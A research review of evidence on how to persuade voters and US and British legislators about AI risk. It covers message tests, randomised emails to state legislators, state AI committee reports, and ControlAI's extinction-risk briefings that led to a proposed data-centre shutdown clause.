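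Most of this research comes from people with a stake in the results. Seismic wants to mobilise the public, and a finding that the public responds to jobs and children supports the campaigns it wants to run. But its researchers also fear extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to come last. Roniger's experiment received money from Lightspeed Grants, which funds work on risks from advanced AI. The Institute for Family Studies opposes federal preemption. Engagious doesn't say who paid, but a script in favour of "safety guardrails" suggests that the client wanted regulation. The FrameWorks Institute doesn't name its funder either, and partners who work on AI's effects on society advised it on its messages.

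Lundgren and Tallberg's study is the strongest of the six because they registered their main hypotheses in advance, had by far the largest sample and deliberately used neutral wording. But it provides the least evidence about extinction, since none of its proposals uses the word. The most relevant evidence on catastrophic risk comes from the dial tests, the weakest of the six studies. A larger experiment that randomly gave some people the executives' warnings and others the Hugging Face story would resolve much of the uncertainty.

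None of these studies measured what people did afterwards, and in nearly all of them participants heard only one side at a time, whereas opponents reply in a real campaign. Engagious also tested an optimistic script against regulation, and participants didn't believe most of its promises about health, food and the economy. The objection that lasted came from some conservative men, who worried that if the US regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of them wanted a binding international agreement, which is far more ambitious than a kill switch and which no state legislature can deliver.

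## What studies of US state legislators show

Most American AI laws come from state legislatures, so campaigners need to know what persuades legislators as well as voters. The main experiment on legislators dates from late 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Schiff and Schiff, two political scientists at Purdue University, worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email about 7,300 state legislative offices, inviting legislators to a webinar on AI that December.

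The researchers wrote six versions of the email and assigned them at random. Two told a story, two offered expert information with fact sheets, and two only described the think tank and linked to its website, as a control. Within each pair, one email focused on economic and geopolitical competition and the other on AI's social and ethical effects. One office might read about the growing rivalry between the US and China, and another about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

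Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, or signed up for or attended the webinar. Their article, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, reports that, compared with the control emails, stories increased engagement by 34% and expert information by 28%. The difference between the two is too small to show that stories work better. Legislators in both parties were just as interested in ethics as in competition.

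The 34% gain is relative, so the number of additional offices it represents depends on how many engaged with the control emails. If 10% did, then 13.4% of the offices that received a story would have engaged, a gain of 3.4 percentage points. If the researchers divided the offices evenly, each type of email went to about 2,430 of them, so the stories would have engaged about 83 more offices than the control emails and 15 more than the expert information. If only 3% of control offices had engaged, the gain from stories would be about one percentage point, or 25 offices. In either case, most offices would not have engaged with the email.

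The experiment shows what gets an office's attention, but not how the legislator will vote. An aide may have clicked without telling the legislator, and someone who wants to block AI laws has as much reason to attend a webinar on them as someone who wants to pass them.

The experiment can't show whether the ethics frame or the competition frame does better than a neutral description of AI, because even the control emails used one of the two. It also included no message about extinction, probably because the subject got little attention in state politics eighteen months before the 2023 extinction statement.

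Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions also engaged more, as did states that had not yet legislated on AI. These findings could help campaigners decide where to spend time, though the second is less useful now because far fewer states lack AI laws.

### Agreement about the danger

In a survey that followed the email experiment, legislators from both parties agreed more about AI's risks than about what government should do. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) invited 7,355 state legislators to take the survey, but only 129 offices, about 2%, did. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators, and nobody from California or Texas took part.

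| Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support legislation on privacy | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in police use of AI | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating work | 30% | 18% |

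The sample contained only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a gap between the parties of less than roughly 18 points could easily be chance. The gaps on regulation, policing and weapons are bigger than that, but the gap on work isn't. Even among Democrats, fewer than a third thought the risks of automating work outweighed the benefits, which suggests that unions still had to persuade their usual allies.

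Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found a similar split among elected officials in counties, towns and cities in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. They surveyed 524 officials in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 in 2023, after it. Officials from the two parties expected much the same effects from AI, but Democrats were consistently more supportive of regulation.

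Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% between the two surveys. It rose most among Republicans, from 43% to 68%, which narrowed the gap between the parties from 32 points to 16. ChatGPT is the obvious cause, though Hatz and colleagues can't rule out others. If a single product could change officials' minds that much within a year, legislators' 2021 answers are a poor guide to what they think after the attack on Hugging Face.

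It is also hard to learn from surveys which words officials like. Hatz and colleagues found that 72% of respondents supported regulation to ensure that AI systems are "safe, robust, and fair". An official worried about power plant safety and one worried about biased hiring could both agree, so the figure doesn't show whether "safe" or "fair" attracted the support. Only 52% supported auditing hiring systems for bias. Support may have been lower because of the subject, the remedy or the more specific wording, although 76% supported retraining for workers, which is also fairly specific.

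### What turns an AI bill into a party fight

Besides surveying legislators, Jacobson and colleagues studied AI laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed between 2019 and 2022. They identify four "partisan triggers", choices that can set the parties against each other:

- how supporters define the problem
- which policy tool they propose
- who speaks for and against the bill
- which existing policy area the bill falls into

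In political science, a subsystem is the people and institutions that usually deal with a subject such as policing, along with their habitual arguments. AI was too new to have its own subsystem, so a sponsor could present the same bill as a matter of criminal justice, education or government use of technology, depending on which looked politically easiest. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping".

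| Law | What it required | Problem its supporters emphasised | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to documents on software that assesses defendants before trial | Racial bias at first, then transparency | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Notice and consent before AI reviews a video interview | Privacy and transparency | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Reports on applicants' race from employers that rely only on AI to choose whom to interview | Racial bias | A small block of Republicans opposed it |
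| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers to test their own pricing systems and report the results | Discrimination | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | A pause on new facial recognition for police and schools, and temporary rules | Several harms, including racial discrimination | Some Republicans supported it |

In Idaho, supporters of the bill first argued that software for assessing defendants allowed racial bias. A lawyer for the state's criminal defence attorneys replied that this problem was theoretical, whereas the existing bail system, which the software might help to replace, was already unfair. The bill's Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then changed his argument, saying the main concern was that nobody could see how much weight the software gave to each factor. Legislators removed the requirement to show that the software was free from bias and passed the rest unanimously.

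The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, was an unexpected ally and was central to drafting the bill, because its members lose business when software helps courts release people without bail. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) testified about a 2017 lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions, which interested legislators who had opposed the bill. The insurers and the ACLU wanted the software open to inspection for different reasons. This is the sort of agreement Sunstein described, and it helped the bill pass.

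But defendants lost the protection against bias that the original bill would have given them. Chen warned in 2023 that the word "safety" would narrow the remedies people asked for, but she had no example of an AI law weakened in this way. Idaho's law comes close, although "transparency" replaced fairness there, not "safety".

The two Colorado laws are harder to explain by wording. The insurance law passed on a party-line vote, and some of its most vocal opponents supported the facial recognition law a year later. If the policy tool were the main trigger, the facial recognition law should have split the parties more, because it stopped agencies from buying a product. The insurance law only required companies to test themselves and report, without any enforcement.

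The witnesses differed much more. In 2021, ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the insurance bill or asked for radical changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. In 2022, six academics supported the facial recognition bill, and only a security industry association and the facial recognition company Clearview AI opposed it. Police, who would be subject to the rules, were divided.

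Jacobson and colleagues credit the sponsors of the 2022 law with combining schools and policing, which kept it out of the usual argument about crime. That probably helped, but it is at least as likely that Republicans were more willing to restrict the government than to restrict insurance companies, and that insurers had better lobbyists than Clearview. Businesses later opposed Colorado's 2024 act in the same way.

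Four cases are too few to separate the effects of the triggers, which often changed together. In Illinois, for example, sponsors shifted their focus from transparency to racial bias at the same time as they replaced notices with compulsory reports. Jacobson and colleagues also looked only at bills that passed, so their evidence wouldn't include a frame that caused a bill to fail in committee.

They doubt that the early agreement went very deep, and call some of it "pseudo-consensus". Republicans could support a notice requirement because it was cheap and implicitly accepted the use of AI in hiring. Democrats could support it as a first step towards something stronger. Representative Flowers, an Illinois Democrat, warned that notices might do nothing about racial discrimination while giving employers cover to use the software.

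Jacobson and colleagues suggest that leaving the problem vague may be a good way to get a first law passed, though it can make the law harder to implement. They also think the chance to do this is shrinking, since AI developers have learned to coordinate their lobbying. The super PACs that spent millions in the Bores race didn't exist when legislators passed these laws.

None of the cases involved extinction. It fits the description of a promising subject in one respect, because it is a new problem that neither party has traditionally owned. But campaigners who worry about it usually want audits, limits on release or an off switch, and only 38% of the Republicans in the survey preferred that kind of formal regulation.

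### Briefings, lobbyists and colleagues

Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, measured an outcome closer to a vote. A staff member of a state legislature's Veterans Caucus briefed legislators one-on-one on veterans' bills, with the bills for each briefing chosen at random. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Zelizer described an experiment with about 75 legislators and 16 bills.

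The briefings raised cosponsorship, a legislator's public endorsement of a bill, by 60% over the usual rate. If 10 legislators in 100 would have cosponsored a bill anyway, 16 would after a briefing. When the staff member criticised a bill with a drafting flaw, legislators who heard the criticism were less likely to cosponsor the bill or vote for it, so they were responding to what the briefing said, not just to the attention.

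The briefings also increased polarisation. Legislators already inclined to support a bill became more likely to sign it, while those unlikely to support it stayed unconvinced. Information had the largest effect on legislators who shared the briefer's views. A campaigner who briefs friendly legislators may therefore gain sponsors quickly without getting closer to a majority.

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer 2023), a later study, is more discouraging. It reports four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures and found no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise changed legislators' public positions. The results may differ because the caucus's staff member worked for legislators, while a lobbyist works for a client. Veterans' bills are also unusually uncontroversial. Either way, an AI campaign group writing to a legislator it has never met is in much the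 same position as the lobbyists.

Legislators may be easier to reach through their colleagues. The Niskanen Center also describes research finding that when a legislator moves to a new committee mid-term, the legislator's usual cosponsors start to vote with them more often on that committee's subjects, apparently because they trust a friend who now knows more. Convincing one well-placed committee member could therefore influence several votes. Alex Bores deliberately takes a similar approach with the private group chat he runs for nine Democratic legislators.

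### Whether public concern reaches lawmakers

People who test messages on the public usually hope that legislators will notice what the public cares about. Daniel Schiff looked for evidence that they do in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), which covers Congress and not the states. He collected 4.9 million tweets from 2017 to 2019 that used the hashtag #AI, and 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress. He sorted them by keyword into three frames: innovation, ethics and competition with other countries.

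Members of Congress tweeted more about AI in weeks when the public did. When public tweets rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, they posted about 1.5 more tweets than their baseline of 6.7 a week, a rise of 22%. The link in the other direction was much weaker, at about 2%.

Only the innovation frame showed the same clear pattern. Public tweets about ethics were associated with a 13% rise in Congress's tweets about ethics, but that was only a quarter of a tweet a week and could have been chance. The competition frame showed essentially no link. Over the three years, ethics grew from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half of them, but the people using the hashtag don't seem to have caused that growth.

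People who write #AI in a tweet are a poor substitute for voters, since they are probably more enthusiastic about the technology than most. A news story could also have prompted both groups to respond in the same week. Schiff warns against treating the results as proof of cause and effect, and notes that an "AI safety" frame has become popular since the period he studied.

*How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from CSMaP at New York University, reports that state legislators respond to both local constituents and national politicians, and that politically engaged partisans in their own state influence them most. If so, a message that party activists repeat may matter more than one that appeals to the average voter, but public message tests rarely measure whether activists repeat a message.

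### What state committees wrote down

Many states appointed a committee or task force to study AI before legislating. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found such committees in 31 states, 18 of which had published reports. They recorded every risk mentioned in each report and compared them with the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue based on 65 documents from the research literature.

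| Risk | Share of state reports that mention it | Share of research documents that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 61% | 63% |
| Systems that work worse for some groups | 50% | 17% |
| More inequality and worse jobs | 44% | 41% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 5% | 33% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 0% | 48% |

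There were only 18 reports, so 16% means three of them. The table suggests that officials shared civil society's concerns much more than those of the catastrophic-risk community. They took jobs and discrimination about as seriously as researchers did.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the committees, as Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge. The catalogue consists of documents written to list AI's risks, while a state committee might spend most of its report on using chatbots to answer residents' questions. Thakur works at the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigned to keep discrimination in the EU code, although the finding that states already discuss discrimination hardly helps that campaign.

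A bigger problem is that the reports were poor predictors of legislation. Most date from 2024 or earlier. California's entry is a 2023 report on generative AI, and the analysis omits the 2025 expert report on frontier models that helped SB 53 become law. Illinois's committee, like all the others, wrote nothing about AI pursuing its own goals, but the state's legislature passed a frontier AI bill two years later.

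Committees also used "high-risk" without defining it. The Texas committee proposed compulsory risk assessments for "high-risk" AI in government and business. Leaving the term undefined probably made it easier for members to agree, but whoever drafted the bill would have to decide what counted as high-risk, a question EU lawmakers had debated for years. Colorado's task force, which was considering an existing law, asked for a more specific definition of "consequential decisions".

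Unions and community groups had little part in most of these discussions. New Jersey's committee promised to prioritise underserved communities, but its 35 outside advisers included 19 from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. Wisconsin's committee argued that workers should "have a seat at the table", almost the same request that Britain's Trades Union Congress had made before the Bletchley summit. The choice of advisers may partly explain why the reports cover AI's benefits in more depth than its risks.

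### What campaigners can take from this

None of these studies compares the messages that groups in this debate use. A limited search of published research found no experiment that randomly assigned legislators to receive arguments about extinction, jobs or child safety, though one may exist. ControlAI has taken extinction warnings directly to lawmakers, but these meetings can't replace a randomised comparison because the lawmakers chose to take part.

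An advocacy group could run such an experiment fairly cheaply. It could offer a meeting to all 7,300 or so legislative offices and randomly vary whether the invitation mentioned extinction, jobs, children or AI in general. With about 1,800 offices per message, and if 10% accepted the general invitation, the group could reliably detect differences in acceptance of about three percentage points. It could then track which legislators went on to sponsor a bill. Some legislators would compare notes with colleagues who had received a different message, so the group would do better to randomise by state than by office, though that would make small differences harder to detect.

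Extinction came last in Seismic's test of the public, but that is weak evidence that it fails with legislators. Legislators have to defend their votes to lobbyists and colleagues, and may find a specific danger paired with a specific rule easier to defend than voters would. The state committees' silence isn't much better evidence, because most of them had finished their work before the incidents of 2026.

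For ordinary outreach, campaigners can use either a story or a fact sheet, as long as it is accurate, and needn't assume that Republicans will ignore material about ethics. Dropping racial bias from an argument calls for more care. It can win a unanimous vote, as it did in Idaho, but a civil rights group should decide beforehand whether it would still want the bill without protection against racial bias, since its allies may be happy to pass it that way.

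## ControlAI's extinction briefings to lawmakers

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, has been telling legislators since late 2024 that AI could cause human extinction. Seismic advised campaigners against this message after its message test. British MPs and their staff gave ControlAI similar advice early on, predicting that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but 125 British legislators had signed such a statement by May 2026.

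### How a briefing works

ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025), who runs the British campaign, describes looking first for legislators with a known interest in AI, which was slow, and then emailing others cold. García Martínez kept writing until people answered, and some were grateful for the reminders.

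A briefing lasts about 45 minutes, and two ControlAI staff usually attend. They open by showing the legislator the Center for AI Safety's 2023 extinction statement and letting them read the names of the signatories. If the staff simply claimed that AI could wipe out humanity, the legislator would ask how, and a campaigner has little authority to answer. Then they explain why the signatories might be worried. They say AI is "grown, not built", meaning that engineers train it on large amounts of data instead of writing it line by line like ordinary software, so they can't tell from inspecting it how it will behave.

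The staff also compare AI with bridges, aircraft and medicines, whose makers must show they are safe before anyone uses them. They bring press articles and a YouGov poll in which 87% of British respondents wanted the same rule for AI. If a legislator suspects that executives are exaggerating to attract investors, the staff point out that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the risks and that some company employees were willing to forfeit millions of dollars in shares to speak out too.

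At the end they ask the legislator to support a short campaign statement. It says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a global priority, that specialised AI boosts "growth, innovation, and public services", and that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. It also calls on the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems.

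### What the staff learned

García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the first 70 or so legislators were only somewhat familiar with AI. An MP typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. Many legislators therefore welcomed a meeting where they could ask "silly questions". Terms such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking" made the discussion harder to follow, so García Martínez recommends explaining the ideas without them. Legislators also need to be able to repeat the argument, because constituents and colleagues will ask why they signed.

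ControlAI found conversations with legislators' staff useful for practice, because staff asked more questions and said frankly what they hadn't understood. One staffer thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". Legislators were nearly always polite, so ControlAI learned to judge a meeting by what they did afterwards, such as signing the statement or introducing a colleague.

García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* adds lessons from meetings up to February 2026. Of 140 first briefings, 126 were with legislators in person. MPs made up 42% of the sample, members of the Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%. A legislator's party mattered less than whether they had worked on computing or environmental problems. One legislator stopped the briefing halfway to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about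 it?", and ControlAI's staff have suggested next steps much earlier since then.

García Martínez also concluded that a campaigner shouldn't abandon a central message because a handful of people dislike it. That is reasonable as a matter of honesty, since someone who believes extinction is possible shouldn't hide that belief. But it also means ControlAI has never tried leaving out the word "extinction", so its staff can't know how much using it hurts their campaign.

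### From signatures to a shutdown clause

The first ten or so signatures were the hardest to get because early supporters had no colleagues beside them and felt they were taking a bigger risk. After 40 or 50 signatures, supporters began introducing others, and García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster".

Recruitment seems to have sped up and then slowed. About a third of the first 70 legislators signed, which gives roughly 25 supporters by mid-May 2025. The number of supporters passed 100 that December, a gain of about 11 a month. It reached 125 on 5 May 2026, a gain of about five a month. ControlAI may have been running out of legislators who were easy to persuade, or its staff may have been spending more time helping existing supporters to act.

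Those supporters acted in January 2026, when the House of Lords held two debates that touched on superintelligence, one of them about an international moratorium. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026) records a peer asking the government to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban.

In March, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, proposed an addition to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which he had drafted with ControlAI's help. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists 11 co-sponsors: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru and an independent. The clause would let the government create "last-resort powers" for a minister to shut down a data centre or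 the AI systems running in it. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- someone or something had compromised an important computer network
- an AI system in use at a data centre had caused or contributed to this
- the result posed a "catastrophic risk"

Data centres would have to install shutdown equipment and hold regular drills. The clause defines catastrophic risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. It doesn't use the word "extinction" and, unlike California's SB 53, has no casualty threshold, so a long power cut that killed nobody could count.

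The clause also fits ControlAI's main aim poorly. It covers only AI that a company has made available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services, and only after a network has been compromised. On a plain reading, the minister could not stop a London company from secretly training a superintelligent system. The only part that clearly deals with development requires the government to publish reports every six months, which would have to discuss superintelligence. Yet ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, said the clause would help if someone were developing superintelligence in Britain, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

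MPs debated the clause on 16 June 2026 with many other proposals. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) shows that Sobel began his argument with the economic importance of data centres. The government hadn't endorsed his clause and had a large majority that day, so the clause almost certainly failed. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records that MPs rejected another new clause, on digital sovereignty, by 255 votes to 77.

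Sobel returned on 8 September with a separate bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence, which ControlAI had drafted. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Burnham in support, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government called the bill the wrong approach. MPs were due to debate it in November, but private members' bills like this one very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes.

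### An assessment by allies

The most detailed assessment of the campaign is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do good as efficiently as possible. The post isn't independent. It discloses that its co-author lgonza belongs to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and that ControlAI commented on the draft.

ControlAI's recruitment was compared with that of eight other British campaigns. Four of the nine asked individual members of Parliament to back a specific position and reported clear totals. The table adds monthly averages.

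| Campaign | What legislators backed | Signatures | Period | All legislators per month | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Statement on extinction risk and binding rules | 125, including about 47 MPs | 16 months | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour | Climate and Nature Bill | 246, including 192 MPs | 5.5 years | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge | Referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | 12 months | 7.3 | 7.3 |
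| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | Climate change law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 | 9.8 |

lgonza and the co-author put ControlAI at or near the top for speed. That holds if all legislators count equally. Among MPs, who decide whether a government bill survives, ControlAI only matched Zero Hour and was less than half as fast as the People's Pledge. The comparison is still creditable, because ControlAI had about three staff working on Parliament and an unfamiliar subject. The People's Pledge had Boris Johnson's signature within ten days and a poll showing 61% support before it began.

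The post also says that ControlAI's signatories make up about 8.9% of all parliamentarians. That figure seems to come from dividing all 125 signatories by the combined membership of the two Houses at Westminster, but only 93 of them sit there. Those 93 are closer to 6.6% of Westminster's members.

About 48.5% of legislators who hadn't already signed did so after a briefing, up from a third in 2025. If that rate applies to all of the roughly 160 meetings, briefings produced at most about 80 signatures, so more than a third of the signatories must have signed without a briefing. Perhaps five to ten of these signed because of constituents' emails. The rest probably heard about the campaign from colleagues or already agreed with it.

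The post concludes that funding ControlAI is among the most cost-effective options for people worried about extinction. The comparison can't support that conclusion because it measures how fast signatures arrived, not whether they make a ban more likely.

### What the signatures can show

ControlAI has disproved the prediction that nobody would sign, but it had no comparison group, so it hasn't shown that talking about extinction works better than other topics. The same staff might have collected 200 signatures on a statement about children and chatbots.

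The legislators also chose to take part. Andrea (2026), Miotti's report on the campaign, describes contacting every British lawmaker, so more than nine in ten either declined or never engaged. The conversion rate may have risen because the pitch improved, or because supporters made introductions and would naturally recommend sympathetic colleagues.

Signing also commits legislators to little. The statement reports what scientists and executives have said about extinction, and a legislator can accept that they said it without sharing their fear. Its only request is that the government keep an existing promise. Fewer people seem to have backed the stronger demand for a ban, though some signers of the September letter may never have signed the original statement.

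The campaign's emphasis on national security makes the effect of "extinction" harder to isolate. The statement mentions both, but Miotti describes the signatories as "recognizing superintelligence as a national security threat". The September letter to Burnham used similar language, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* puts "security" in its title, and the amendment belonged to a cyber-security bill. So the campaign relied more on the word "security" as it moved from conversations towards legislation. The British government already favoured that word when it renamed its AI institute.

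This is probably sensible, because a legislator needs a harm that the law can define. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was the only sitting legislator to sign the extinction statement in 2023, according to lgonza's post. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reported that in 2024 he wanted to know "what is the threat or the harm that we're trying to stop". His Republican colleague Jay Obernolte said that year that more lawmakers were questioning whether advanced models were so dangerous. In 2026 Obernolte was sponsoring the FRONTIER Act.

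Events also changed minds, and García Martínez acknowledges the influence of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, reports that American legislators were already discussing existential fears at a closed roundtable in April 2026. By September they were also reacting to the Hugging Face attack and to extinction warnings from Anthropic researchers. The letter to Burnham is dated 11 September, in the middle of these events, so ControlAI can't claim all the credit for it.

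### Washington in 2023

Orpheus took a more cautious approach in an earlier set of 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff, held in May and June 2023 while working for the Center for AI Safety. Orpheus and hath discuss these meetings in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*. Orpheus also emailed strangers and found them busy, curious and grateful for the chance to ask basic questions, such as what a large language model is. Some had expected trouble from "SkyNet-like AIs" before the meeting.

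Orpheus mentioned loss of control only as one danger in a longer list, and later regretted not giving it more weight. Staff often took extinction seriously but were glad to leave it to someone else. About four seemed both very concerned and able to help with legislation.

Orpheus gained four allies from at least 50 meetings, a much lower rate than ControlAI's one signature from every two briefings, but gaining an ally is different from getting a signature. The 12 MPs, including Sobel, who put their names to the shutdown clause might be a closer equivalent to Orpheus's allies. Orpheus also mostly met junior staff, while ControlAI usually met the legislators.

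Many of the staff asked whether Orpheus had draft legislation, and it didn't. ControlAI had reached the drafting stage by 2026. This may matter as much as its blunter language, because lawmakers who accept that AI could end humanity still need a bill to vote for.

### Unions and civil society

The endorsers listed on ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* include Mary Robinson, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, and the head of the Future of Life Institute, but no unions. Their absence is weak evidence that the word "extinction" put unions off, because the British campaign mainly asked individual legislators to sign. One of those legislators, the Labour MP John McDonnell, has long been close to the unions and backed both the shutdown clause and the September letter.

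The rest of the statement may be a bigger obstacle for unions than its first sentence. A union whose members are losing work to a specialised AI system would find it hard to endorse a text that praises such systems for boosting growth and public services. It also asks for rules only on the most powerful AI, and those rules would do nothing for the worker in the TUC's 2023 letter who was fired by an algorithm.

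ControlAI deliberately keeps its demands narrow. On its American page, it rules out supporting policies that don't address extinction risk from superintelligence, such as a moratorium on data centres. This avoids a conflict with electricians but offers nothing to the office workers' union that wants the moratorium. ControlAI can still campaign alongside unions, and it signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration with teachers' and actors' unions. To bring the TUC into its British campaign, it would probably have to add a demand such as a right to a human decision on dismissal, which its own rule seems to exclude.
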